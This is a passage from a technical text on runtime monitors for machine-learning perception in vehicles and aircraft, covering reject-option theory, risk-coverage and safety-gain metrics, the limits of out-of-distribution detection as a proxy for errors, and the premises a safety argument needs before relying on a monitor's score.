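If an accepted error costs 20 times as much as a rejection, the monitor should reject every output that has more than a 5 percent chance of being wrong. The estimated probability needs to be accurate only near this threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-class example in which a rejection costs 0.2 and an error costs 1. The system should then accept a label only if its probability of being correct is above 0.8, so values of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

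In the running example, the monitor rejects 6,500 frames and prevents 1,600 errors. It is worth having if an error is more than about 4.1 times as bad as a rejection. This figure is an average over all the rejected frames, while Chow's rule applies to each frame separately. Frames just above the threshold are usually less likely to be wrong than frames far above it, so a monitor can be worth having overall and still reject too many frames.

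Developers often can't weigh rejections against errors, because a delay and an injury have no common unit. They can instead limit the error rate among accepted outputs and accept as many as that limit allows, or fix the share of outputs to accept and minimise the errors among them. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) notes that a limit on rejections suits cases where the bottleneck is the speed at which people can process rejected inputs. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both approaches lead to the same strategy as weighing rejections against errors, which is to reject inputs whose expected loss is above a threshold. Only the position of the threshold differs (and inputs exactly on it may need a random choice). Any score that puts the inputs in the same order as their expected loss can be used, even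 if it isn't a probability.

These results assume that the developer knows the true probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) points out that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

### The risk-coverage curve

Coverage is the share of outputs that the monitor accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them:

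coverage = 93,500 / 100,000 = 93.5 percent

selective risk = 400 / 93,500 ≈ 0.43 percent

Without the monitor, coverage is 100 percent and the risk is 2 percent. Each threshold gives one pair of coverage and risk values, and these pairs form the risk-coverage curve.

Random and perfect rejection are useful reference points for reading the curve. A monitor that rejected 6,500 frames at random would catch about 130 errors and leave the selective risk at 2 percent. A perfect monitor would reject exactly the 2,000 wrong outputs and reach zero risk at 98 percent coverage. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives the general limit. If a model has accuracy *a* and the score orders its outputs perfectly, the accepted outputs are all correct up to coverage *a*. At any higher coverage *k*, their accuracy is *a*/*k*. In the running example,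 even a perfect score would therefore leave a risk of about 1 percent at 99 percent coverage.

Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap between this limit and a real curve to five causes: ambiguous data, a model that is too simple, a poor ordering of the outputs, a finite test sample, and practical imperfections such as distribution shift. A better score mainly improves the ordering.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

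Coverage doesn't distinguish a useful rejection from a needless one. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that do. Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard is what remains, and availability cost is the loss in the system's ability to do its job. If every output is simply right or wrong and all errors are equally dangerous, each measure is a share of all frames:

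| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | 1,600 (safety gain: 1.6%) | 400 (residual hazard: 0.4%) | 2,000 |
| Right | 4,900 (availability cost: 4.9%) | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

The general definitions use two sums, both taken over what happens after a given output. The safety return adds up how safe the system is, and the mission return adds up how much of its task it completes. Safety gain is the average safety return with the monitor minus the average without it. Residual hazard is the average safety return of a perfect model minus that of the monitored one. Availability cost is the average mission return without the monitor minus the average with it.

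The table follows from the definitions of two returns. The safety return is 0 for an output that is wrong and accepted, and 1 otherwise. The monitor therefore raises it from 0 to 1 on the 1,600 errors that it rejects, and a perfect model would also raise it on the other 400. The mission return is 0 for an output that is right and rejected, and 1 otherwise, so the monitor lowers it on the 4,900 correct frames that it rejects.

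Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate, here 2 percent. The safety gain divided by the error rate is the detection rate, here 80 percent, which resembles diagnostic coverage in functional safety. The availability cost divided by the share of correct outputs is the false alarm rate, here 5 percent. The availability cost includes only rejections of correct outputs, whereas Chow's rule penalizes all 6,500 rejections. A car that slows down for a good reason still loses time, so a developer has to decide which count fits the system.

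Often no monitor is best on all three measures. Guerin and colleagues compared two monitors for an image classifier in a test that included pictures with altered brightness. An autoencoder had a safety gain of 0.184 and an availability cost of 0.304, while a monitor using the classifier's own features had 0.074 and 0.154. If rejecting a wrong prediction does no harm, the autoencoder is the better choice when an error is more than about 1.4 times as harmful as a needless rejection.

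### What the frame counts leave out

Frame counts can make a monitor look much better than it is. Guerin and colleagues also simulated a car with an emergency brake and a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. The monitor checked the image contrast and whether detections were consistent from frame to frame, and any alarm stopped the car. They ran 53 simulations with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and sensor faults, and evaluated the same monitor in two ways:

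| Method | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting detector errors in each frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Simulating what the car does | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

On a per-frame count, the monitor removes about three-quarters of the hazard with little loss of availability. In the simulation, it prevented only half of the accidents and cut availability by 80 percent. Availability fell this much because a single false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run.

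A needless rejection can also be dangerous. In another experiment by Guerin and colleagues, a drone in an emergency looked for a safe place to land, and a monitor checked each candidate site. If the monitor rejected them all, the drone opened a parachute wherever it was. The safety gain was 0.805 when measured over the candidate sites, but only 0.108 when measured by the safety of the place where the drone came down. For some images it was negative because the monitor had rejected good sites. Guerin and colleagues criticise coverage and selective risk because these metrics cannot represent this kind of harm. SMIRK's mistaken rejections are also dangerous because they cancel the braking.

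Errors also differ in severity. Reading a speed limit of 30 as 20 is less serious than reading a stop sign as a speed limit of 30, but each counts as one error. *UtilityBench* (2026), which evaluates language models, proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage and still differ in the total severity of their errors.

### When errors are rare

Suppose the developer improves the model until it errs on only 200 of the 100,000 frames, and the monitor still catches 80 percent of errors and rejects 5 percent of correct outputs. The monitor then catches 160 errors and rejects 4,990 correct outputs, so about 97 percent of its rejections are needless, up from 75 percent.

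The monitor has not become less accurate. There are simply fewer errors to find, while the number of correct frames that can cause a false alarm has hardly changed. If *e* is the model's error rate, *d* the share of errors that the monitor catches and *f* the share of correct outputs that it rejects, then

needless share of rejections = *f*(1 − *e*) / (*f*(1 − *e*) + *de*)

The monitor would have to reject only about 0.5 percent of correct frames, a tenth of its present rate, to bring the share of rejections that are needless back to 75 percent. That figure assumes the monitor still catches 80 percent of the errors, and a better model's remaining errors may be harder to catch.

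The monitor also becomes harder to justify. It now makes 5,150 rejections to prevent 160 errors, so an error must be about 32 times as harmful as a rejection to justify using it, compared with about four times before. That may well be true of a collision and a brief slowdown. But even without the monitor, the improved model does better than the old model with it, making 200 errors rather than 400 and rejecting no frames rather than 6,500.

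### Why AUROC and calibration error are not enough

Researchers usually compare scores by AUROC, which here is the chance that a random wrong output scores higher than a random correct one. AUROC doesn't depend on how often the model errs, so it is the same for the model with 2,000 errors and the model with 200. It also combines all thresholds, while a deployed monitor uses one.

Two monitors with the same AUROC can therefore perform very differently. Suppose monitor A gives high scores to 80 percent of the errors and 5 percent of the correct outputs, while monitor B gives high scores to all the errors and 25 percent of the correct outputs. Each gives low scores to the rest, and the order within the high and low groups is random. Both have an AUROC of 0.875. If the car can tolerate 4,900 needless rejections, A catches 1,600 of the 2,000 errors and B only about 400. B is better if the monitor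 must catch every error and the car can tolerate 24,500 needless rejections.

Calibration error measures something else, namely whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy. The usual version, expected calibration error, sorts outputs into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σₘ (*nₘ*/*n*) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where *nₘ* of the *n* outputs fall into bin *m*. A model that is right on 98 percent of frames and reports a confidence of 0.98 for every one of them has a calibration error of zero. Its confidence is useless for rejection, because no threshold separates the errors from the rest.

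Improving calibration may therefore do little for rejection. Rabanser and Papernot show that corrections that only rescale confidence rarely change the ranking of outputs, so they barely move the risk-coverage curve. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that most calibration methods they tested were useless or harmful for telling right outputs from wrong ones. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023), however, argues that suitable techniques can help in certain tasks.

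The results of Zhu and colleagues also show how much the choice of measure matters. For one network on CIFAR-10, label smoothing, a training method that discourages extreme probabilities, lowered the AUROC from 90.8 to 81.9 percent. But with the threshold set to accept 95 percent of correct outputs, as in the running example, the share of errors accepted was almost the same, at 45.0 percent with ordinary training and 44.8 percent with label smoothing, so both versions caught about 55 percent of errors. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the same type of network with ordinary training caught about a third of errors. The 80 percent caught in the running example is optimistic by comparison.

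Calibration still matters to a developer who applies Chow's rule directly, because the threshold *c*/*C* is a probability. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports AUROC, selective risk at several fixed coverages, and calibration separately, because how well scores rank outputs is a separate question from whether they can serve as probabilities.

### Newer summary measures

The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, takes the model's error rate into account. Franc and colleagues describe it as the expected selective risk at a randomly chosen coverage. Its weakness is that a few confident errors can dominate it. Among 100 outputs ordered from most to least confident, an error in first place adds about 0.052 to the AURC, compared with about 0.007 for an error in fiftieth place.

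Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, replace selective risk with the number of accepted errors divided by *all* outputs, which for simple right-or-wrong errors is the residual hazard. They call the area under the new curve AUGRC. The two errors in the example above would add 0.010 and about 0.005 to it, which is much closer to their difference in rank. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores on six data sets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five. In one case, the method with lower accuracy and worse ranking had scored better on AURC because of a few confident errors on ambiguous or mislabelled images.

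For a model with accuracy *a*, the new measure has a simple formula:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · *a*(1 − *a*) + ½(1 − *a*)²

AUGRC is about 0.0027 for the model with 2,000 errors and 0.00025 for the model with 200, a difference that AUROC alone doesn't show. But monitors A and B have the same AUROC and watch the same model, so they also have the same AUGRC, even though B lets four times as many errors through at the chosen threshold. Traub and colleagues intend the measure for developing and comparing methods, and recommend evaluating a deployed system at its own threshold. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) similarly warns that a method that does best at 50 to 70 percent coverage can have a favourable area under the curve and still miss more critical cases at 80 percent.

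In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) count every accepted unfamiliar input as an error, alongside ordinary misclassifications. They use one score to detect unfamiliar inputs and another to detect misclassifications, each with its own threshold. Of the two classifiers they trained, the first was better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but the second had the lower AURC on familiar ones and did better on their combined measures. One of these measures, DS-F1, uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the test data, so it shows what the scores could achieve with ideal settings, whereas a safety argument needs the result for thresholds that the developer fixed beforehand.

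### Setting requirements on risk and coverage

Henriksson's doctoral thesis, *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2023), uses a perception model's risk-coverage curve to check whether any rejection threshold meets the numerical safety requirements that follow from the hazard analysis.

His example is a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, with a monitor based on the Mahalanobis distance. He defines risk as one minus the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area that they cover. Coverage is the share of pixels that the monitor accepts. He considers three sample requirements:

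1. The IoU must be 95 percent for objects within 80 metres.
2. Coverage must be 50 percent for inputs within the ODD.
3. In 99 percent of sequences of ten consecutive frames, the IoU may fall below 80 percent in no more than a fifth of the frames.

Without rejection, the network fails the first requirement and meets the second. The data doesn't have labels for enough consecutive frames to test the third. Lowering the threshold until the risk reaches 0.05 lets the network meet the first two requirements but reduces coverage to 62 percent. If the first requirement were an IoU of 98 percent, the network would fail it at any threshold. The developer would then have to revise the requirement, train the network further or narrow the ODD.

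Before building the rest of the system, developers can use this method to see how much coverage they would lose by meeting a requirement, but the example is weak evidence that the network is safe. The curve comes from the training images, on which a network usually does better than on new ones. It also doesn't separate objects within 80 metres from the rest of the scene, and the coverage of 62 percent doesn't distinguish rejected pixels on empty sky from rejected pixels on a pedestrian. Henriksson says the requirements are for research purposes only.

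The choice of target also affects comparisons between models. In an early study, Henriksson and his colleagues added unfamiliar images and measured how much coverage each model had to give up to regain its own normal accuracy. This penalised the better models because they had to regain a higher accuracy, so the team later used the same fixed target for all models.

Rejection reduced the risk in most of Henriksson's experiments but increased it in some. He attributes the increases to unfamiliar scenarios and to overfitting, where a network fits its training data too closely. A developer therefore can't assume that a stricter threshold is always safer.

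## Should the score flag unfamiliar inputs or wrong outputs?

A monitor lowers risk only when it rejects wrong outputs, but many scores measure how unfamiliar an input is. Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs often occur together, because networks usually do worse on unfamiliar inputs. When they don't, the developer has to decide what the monitor is for. Wrong outputs are the better target for rejection, while familiarity can indicate whether earlier test results still apply.

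### Three boundaries

A monitor can try to reject inputs outside the ODD, outside the training distribution or outside the model scope. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a model *f* as the set of inputs that it gets right:

*D_f* = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)}

The scope of a network *f* is the set of inputs *x* for which *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*), where Ω(*x*) is the correct answer. A perfect monitor for *f* accepts exactly these inputs. If engineers retrain the network, its scope changes, even if the data stays the same. The training distribution depends only on the data, and the operational design domain (ODD) is whatever people have specified.

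For many outputs, someone must also decide what counts as right. A detector's box almost never matches an object exactly, so the developer sets a minimum overlap, and a higher minimum makes the scope smaller. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) points out that a model's "domain of competence" depends on how the system uses the output. A delivery drone's model, for example, could be judged by how well the drone lands.

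A model can get a familiar input wrong, even one it was trained on. The network that Guérin and colleagues used misclassifies 127 of its 50,000 training images. *TRIM* examined a standard lidar detector on 6,019 ordinary frames from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. In 918 of them, the detector missed at least one road user in the corridor ahead of the car or misplaced it by more than three metres.

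A model can also give the right output for an unfamiliar input. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, considers a network that estimates an aircraft's position from pictures of a runway. One picture has an eagle in the top left corner, and the training data contains no eagles. Strictly speaking, this picture is outside the training distribution, but Valentin expects the network to handle it well.

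Finally, the ODD can include things that the training data lacks, like the rare European sign in the earlier example. Such a gap can also open after training. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of German stop signs getting a new design. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that an ageing sensor shifts the distribution of sensor data, even though an ODD described in terms of weather, roads and traffic stays the same.

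### A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs

Guérin and colleagues argue that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a proxy for error detection. It assumes that the inputs a network can handle are the same as those its training data covers. To find the best results this proxy could give, they simulated a perfect OOD detector. They could do this because they knew whether each test image came from the familiar or the unfamiliar set.

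The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (a collection of house numbers) as familiar datasets and paired each with nine unfamiliar ones. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained the familiar test images after brightening, blurring or pixelation, and three contained images that an attack algorithm had altered to fool the network. Testing the 27 pairs on two types of network gave 54 experiments. Each experiment measured the share of the network's errors that the perfect detector rejected (its recall) and the share of its rejections that were errors (its precision).

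The detector should do best on new classes, because the network can't be right about any of them. Its precision there was always 1, but its median recall was below 0.93, so in most of these experiments it missed more than 7 percent of the errors. Recall was worse for altered images, where the detector also rejected many correct outputs.

The reason is visible in the accuracy figures for one network, which is right on 93.7 percent of the original CIFAR-10 test images and 55.2 percent of strongly brightened ones. With 10,000 images of each kind, a perfect OOD detector rejects all the brightened images and accepts all the originals:

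| | Rejected (brightened) | Accepted (original) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | 4,480 | 630 |
| Right | 5,520 | 9,370 |

The OOD detector catches about 88 percent of the errors, but more than half of its rejections are needless. The selective risk is 6.3 percent, which is the network's error rate on familiar images. An OOD detector can get below this rate only by mistakenly rejecting familiar images that the network gets wrong.

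Test sets like these also flatter the detector, because they contain so many unfamiliar images. Suppose that a share *n* of all inputs belongs to new classes and that the network gets a share *e* of the familiar ones wrong. The recall of a perfect detector is then

*n* / (*n* + *e*(1 − *n*))

With *e* = 0.063, recall is 0.94 if half the inputs are new. If only one input in a hundred is new, which is closer to ordinary driving, recall drops to 0.14 because most errors then occur on familiar inputs, all of which the detector accepts.

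The definition of OOD is also vague. The same network is still right on 80.4 percent of the images after mild brightening, and the definition doesn't settle whether these images count as unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues note that only the training images are unambiguously in-distribution. Asking people to label the unfamiliar images doesn't solve the problem, because an image that is difficult for a person may be easy for the network.

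Which monitor looks best depends on whether it is meant to flag unfamiliar inputs or wrong outputs. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors on the same data and found that they ranked differently on OOD detection and error detection. The box monitor, for example, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar images. The target also affects how engineers should build a monitor. Building the box monitor's boxes only from correctly classified images, as Henzinger and colleagues did, slightly raised the average recall for errors, from 0.75 to 0.77, and hardly changed the precision.

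### Aiming at errors directly

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose that a monitor should reject any input the deployed model would misclassify, whatever the reason. They tested ImageNet classifiers on images of known classes in unfamiliar styles. On one such set, a standard network classified 36 percent of the images correctly, and a network trained on captioned images classified 61 percent correctly. Rejecting the whole set would discard many correct outputs from either network, while accepting it all would let through many errors.

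In Averly and Chao's tests, the maximum softmax probability was generally the best score for finding errors on known classes, in both familiar and unfamiliar styles. No score was consistently best for new classes. The usual threshold accepts 95 percent of familiar images, whether or not the model classifies them correctly. Averly and Chao suggest accepting 95 percent of the *correctly classified* familiar images instead, which gives a stricter threshold. With this threshold, all five scores rejected more images of new classes on one standard network, and most of the additional familiar images they rejected were ones the network had misclassified.

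Familiarity scores can be almost useless when the errors occur on familiar images. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* tested this with a detector that finds 64.3 percent of the people in a set of everyday photographs. The paper used several monitors to reject photographs in which the detector had probably missed somebody, with thresholds set for a 5 percent false alarm rate. In the photographs that remained, the detector had found between 65.1 and 65.5 percent of the people with each of three familiarity scores, and 84.5 percent with the paper's own monitor, which was trained on examples of misses. Part of this advantage comes from having those examples, but a simpler monitor trained on the same labels reached only 69.1 percent.

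But the right target doesn't guarantee a usable monitor. On the nuScenes frames, the distance to the nearest training examples had an AUROC of 0.617 for detecting misses, and *TRIM*'s trained monitor reached 0.704. To catch 95 percent of the frames with a miss, the trained monitor had to raise a false alarm on 76 percent of the frames without one. The detector's own confidence did worse than chance, probably because crowded frames contain more objects both to miss and to be confident about.

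### Three monitors for a runway detector

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues built one monitor for each boundary and ran them in series. Their detector, a small version of the YOLO network, finds the runway in synthetic images of the view from a landing aircraft. The images come from LARD, a public data set made with Google Earth Studio.

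The ODD required clear daylight, a fully visible runway and an aircraft within a cone of positions and angles. Only 64 percent of the 12,212 training images were inside the cone, which shows that a data set collected for a task may not match the ODD. The team removed the rest and kept 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of five other runways for validation. The test set had 2,212 images of another 79 runways, and some of these images were taken from outside the cone.

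The monitors worked as follows:

1. The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were inside the cone. It used data recorded with each image, which a real aircraft would get from other sensors.
2. The OOD monitor calculated brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges in the image. It rejected the image if any of these values was extreme compared with the training images.
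3. The OMS monitor ran after the detector and applied box abstraction to its logits.

A detection counted as correct only if it overlapped the runway by at least 70 percent. The last column of the table follows from the published figures:

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
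| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| ODD and OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors cut the residual hazard almost in half, from 0.202 to 0.105. But they also rejected correct outputs on 31.1 percent of all images, which is nearly two-fifths of the correct outputs. The outputs they accepted were hardly more reliable than the detector's outputs without monitoring. The ODD and OOD monitors were barely better than chance at detecting errors. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have reduced the residual hazard to about 0.120, so most of the improvement comes from using the detector less often.

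Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because the combined safety gain nearly equals the sum of the separate gains. But the combined gain is 0.097, and the sum is 0.127. If each monitor caught its share of errors independently of the others, the combined gain would be about 0.102, so the result doesn't show that each monitor catches a different type of error.

In a second experiment, the team altered the test images with brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and noise, each at three strengths. The ODD monitor could not detect these changes because the aircraft's recorded position was unchanged. Fog violates the written ODD, but the monitor had no weather data. Over all 15 conditions, the OOD monitor caught 82 percent of the errors but also rejected 71 percent of the correct outputs. In five conditions it rejected every image. It was weakest on mild and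 medium frosted blur, where it caught less than a fifth of the errors.

The OMS monitor rejected 19 percent of the wrong outputs and 17 percent of the right ones, so it barely distinguished them. Dario and colleagues suggest that it fails because it depends on the detector's own processing, which the corruption also disturbs. They therefore recommend checking the input first. They consider frequent rejection acceptable for rare corruptions, but say the monitored system's availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

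### What familiarity is good for

These tables evaluate every monitor by the errors it catches, which isn't entirely fair to the ODD monitor. Suppose the aircraft is rolling by 15 degrees, which is outside the cone, and the detector still finds the runway. If the monitor rejects that image, the tables count the rejection as needless. But the developer never claimed that the detector works at that angle, and the training data contained no such images, so the safety case can't rely on a correct output there.

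Familiarity also has a practical advantage, since a monitor can check it without access to the right answer. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) separates three sources of uncertainty: how well the model fits, how good the input is, and whether the model is being used within its intended scope. For example, if a traffic-sign recogniser is meant for use in Germany, satellite positioning can show whether the car is still in the country. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) adds that the scope check can also measure how similar the current data is to the development data.

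The safety argument needs to account for inputs outside the model's intended scope because a test result is valid only for the test conditions. Suppose a model errs on 0.1 percent of inputs in testing, and 1 percent of inputs in operation are out of scope. If all outputs on those inputs count as wrong, the overall error rate could be about 1.1 percent, eleven times the tested rate. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* therefore includes the probability of out-of-scope use in the argument. In its example, the estimate is based on the fleet's past locations and how often traffic signs have changed, and it increases over time.

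A developer who relies on a monitor trained to predict errors still needs to know when inputs differ from the monitor's training data, because the monitor is itself a learned model with a limited scope. On ordinary photographs, the monitor from *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* led the familiarity scores by almost 20 percentage points. On six kinds of unfamiliar image, such as cartoons, tattoos and bad weather, the average share of people found was 34.2 percent with this monitor and 32.8 percent with the best familiarity score. On sketches, that familiarity score did better, with 32.7 percent against 29.5.

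However, a low score doesn't prove that an input is familiar. Li and colleagues, in their critique of OOD detection, argue that using classifier scores to detect novelty conflates it with uncertainty or with distance between features. Developers can also define the ODD to match the data more closely. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes calculating the ODD from collected data instead of having experts write it by hand. This would leave fewer situations inside the ODD but missing from the data, though it wouldn't address errors on familiar inputs.

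### Defining OOD by performance

Some researchers would keep the term "out-of-distribution" but tie it to how well the model performs. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) suggests that the term could instead mean inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) prefers a definition based on probability density, and argues that a model certainly can't make predictions where the density of the training distribution is arbitrarily small. Valentin's eagle is a counterexample to that argument if "density" literally means the density of whole images.

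Guérin and colleagues mention a more precise definition, under which a set of images is out-of-distribution if the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit. With a limit of 75 percent, the mildly brightened CIFAR-10 images are in-distribution and the strongly brightened ones are not. Because the definition applies only to sets, an operator can use it to detect a decline in a fleet's performance, but a car can't use it to decide whether to reject the current frame.

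Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, apply the same idea to robots. They treat a new group of environments as OOD only if the robot's expected cost there is higher than in training:

*C*_new(*π*) > *C*_train(*π*)

Here *π* is the robot's control policy. The cost lies between 0 and 1. For a robot arm, it could be 0 for a successful grasp and 1 for a failed one. Training guarantees, with high probability, that the expected cost on the training distribution is below a certain bound. If the costs in a new place are too high to be consistent with the bound, the robot flags the place as OOD.

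Suppose the arm is guaranteed to drop at most 10 percent of objects, within the bound's stated confidence, and it drops four of the first five in a new home. At a true rate of 10 percent, a result at least that bad would occur in about one of every 2,200 sets of five, so the home probably differs in a way that affects the task. A different wall colour that leaves the grasps unaffected would not raise an alarm, however unusual it looks. Farid and colleagues can also bound the rates of false alarms and missed alarms.

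Their method needs a handful of trials and a measurement of how badly each one went. A robot arm can detect whether it is holding an object, and a drone can measure how close it came to an obstacle, but a car that has overlooked a pedestrian may have no sign of the failure until it hits them. The method is therefore better suited to deciding whether a robot should keep working in a new place than to rejecting individual camera frames.

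Valentin's definition does apply to individual inputs. He imagines training many versions of a model, with different random seeds or architectures. An input is in-distribution if it has a correct answer, the models' uncertainty estimates are very likely to be reliable on it, and their predictions are close together. The eagle picture would probably pass. A picture of a cat would fail because it has no correct runway position.

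During operation, the monitor can directly observe only the last of these conditions, whether the models agree. Valentin acknowledges that models can agree and still be wrong. For instance, linear models that fit the same data tend to give similar answers far from it, whether or not the pattern continues there. He suggests giving the models different built-in assumptions, which he conjectures would make them more likely to disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

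## What must a safety argument show before it may rely on a score?

A developer who wants a monitor to count as a safety measure has to connect a number computed for one image to fewer injuries on the road. The argument needs seven premises:

1. The developer has listed the dangerous faults, meaning the kinds of wrong output that could lead to harm.
2. For each kind of fault, the score passes the threshold often enough.
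3. The outputs that the monitor accepts are wrong rarely enough.
4. A rejection comes early enough for the fallback to work.
5. The fallback is safe in the situations where rejections happen.
6. The model and the monitor do not fail on the same inputs.
7. All of this holds on the road and not only in the tests.

These premises need different kinds of evidence. A high detection rate, for example, doesn't show that a car has room to stop after the monitor rejects an output.

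*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) separates confidence in an argument's context, evidence and inferences. Suppose a test shows that a monitor catches 95 percent of false pedestrian detections. The context is wrong if the developer assumed the car would never drive in snow, and it does. The evidence is weak if every false detection in the test was a traffic cone. The inference fails if the main danger comes from pedestrians the detector misses, because catching false detections doesn't protect them. More test images of the same kind would make the 95 percent estimate more precise without solving any of these problems.

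### Listing the faults

Papers often give safety as the reason for estimating uncertainty, but they seldom explain how the estimate makes a vehicle safer. *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (Aravantinos and Schlicht, 2020) explains the connection using ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctioning electronics in road vehicles. When engineers can't make a failure rare enough by design, they can add a mechanism that works during operation. They list the possible faults, build a diagnostic to detect each one, and define how the system reacts. In this framework, an uncertainty score is a runtime diagnostic, comparable to a circuit that checks computer memory for corrupted bits.

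The list of errors has to start from the hazards of the whole vehicle, since a neural network is neither safe nor unsafe by itself. It also has to be more specific than the error types researchers usually count. For a detector that draws three-dimensional boxes, Aravantinos and Schlicht would list a missed pedestrian separately from a missed bicycle, and a car mistaken for a pedestrian separately from a pedestrian mistaken for a car. Orientation errors could appear several times, each with a different size and required level of rigour.

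Each fault on the list either occurs or doesn't. If the requirement allows a position error of up to 50 centimetres, an error of 51 centimetres in a pedestrian's position is a fault and an error of 49 centimetres is not. The score can be continuous, but the safety argument depends only on whether it exceeds the threshold when a fault is present.

Hazard analyses, expert reviews and incident records can support the list but cannot prove that it is complete. Hodge and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. A car could recognise every cone in front of a closed lane and still drive into it. A list that covered only errors about single objects would omit that fault, so nobody would test whether the score detects it.

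### Diagnostic coverage

Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous faults that the monitor detects. It has to be calculated for each fault separately, as this invented test shows:

| Fault | Occurrences | Detected | Diagnostic coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian more than 50 cm out of place | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| Pedestrian missed | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Both | 1,000 | 875 | 87.5% |

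The monitor fails to flag four out of five missed pedestrians, even though its overall figure of 87.5 percent looks respectable. That figure would also change if the test contained the two faults in different proportions.

The more often a fault occurs, the higher the monitor's coverage must be. If a detector commits a fault on one frame in 1,000, a monitor with 95 percent coverage lets it through on one frame in 20,000. Reducing that to one frame in a million would require 99.9 percent coverage.

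A developer might instead try to validate the uncertainty number, by showing that a reported uncertainty of 0.2 is realistic. Aravantinos and Schlicht consider this very hard because there is nothing to compare the number with. If two classifiers both recognise a pedestrian in a lidar scan, one with an uncertainty of 0.1 and the other with 0.3, no label shows which number is right. A statistician would estimate uncertainty by repeating the experiment and measuring how the results vary, but a network gives the same answer to the same input every time. Dropout and ensembles produce variation, but it comes from the networks under test and so can't serve as an independent check. People could label uncertainty by drawing a margin around each object's edge, which would capture blur and limited camera resolution but not what the model has failed to learn.

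Aravantinos and Schlicht therefore think validating fault detection directly is more promising. The developer sets a threshold for each fault, runs the monitor on a test set, and counts the faults it detects and those it misses. This method does not require the developer to interpret a particular uncertainty value, such as 0.2.

This makes the task much simpler, but the result depends heavily on the test set. The coverage of a memory check stays about the same wherever the car drives, while a score might detect most errors in fog and few at dusk. Aravantinos and Schlicht justify the comparison with hardware by noting that a network's output can change when a pedestrian moves slightly between two images. To an engineer, such errors look as random as hardware failures. But some errors are systematic: a network that has never learned to recognise people in wheelchairs may miss them repeatedly,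 and an average failure rate describes that risk poorly.

The test objects also have to be unfamiliar to the monitor. Hodge and colleagues warn that monitors built on foundation models may have encountered the supposedly unfamiliar objects in their enormous training sets. High coverage of those objects would then be weak evidence that the monitor covers objects that really are new. They also describe a "feature gap", in which an object differs completely in meaning from anything in the training data but has a similar shape or texture. A score based on features may not rise for such an object.

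### Which inputs the monitor may accept

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, approach the problem from the other side and ask which inputs a monitor may accept. Let *A* be the set of inputs that the monitor accepts as in-distribution, *D* the ODD, and *C* the set of inputs on which the network is certain. They propose four requirements:

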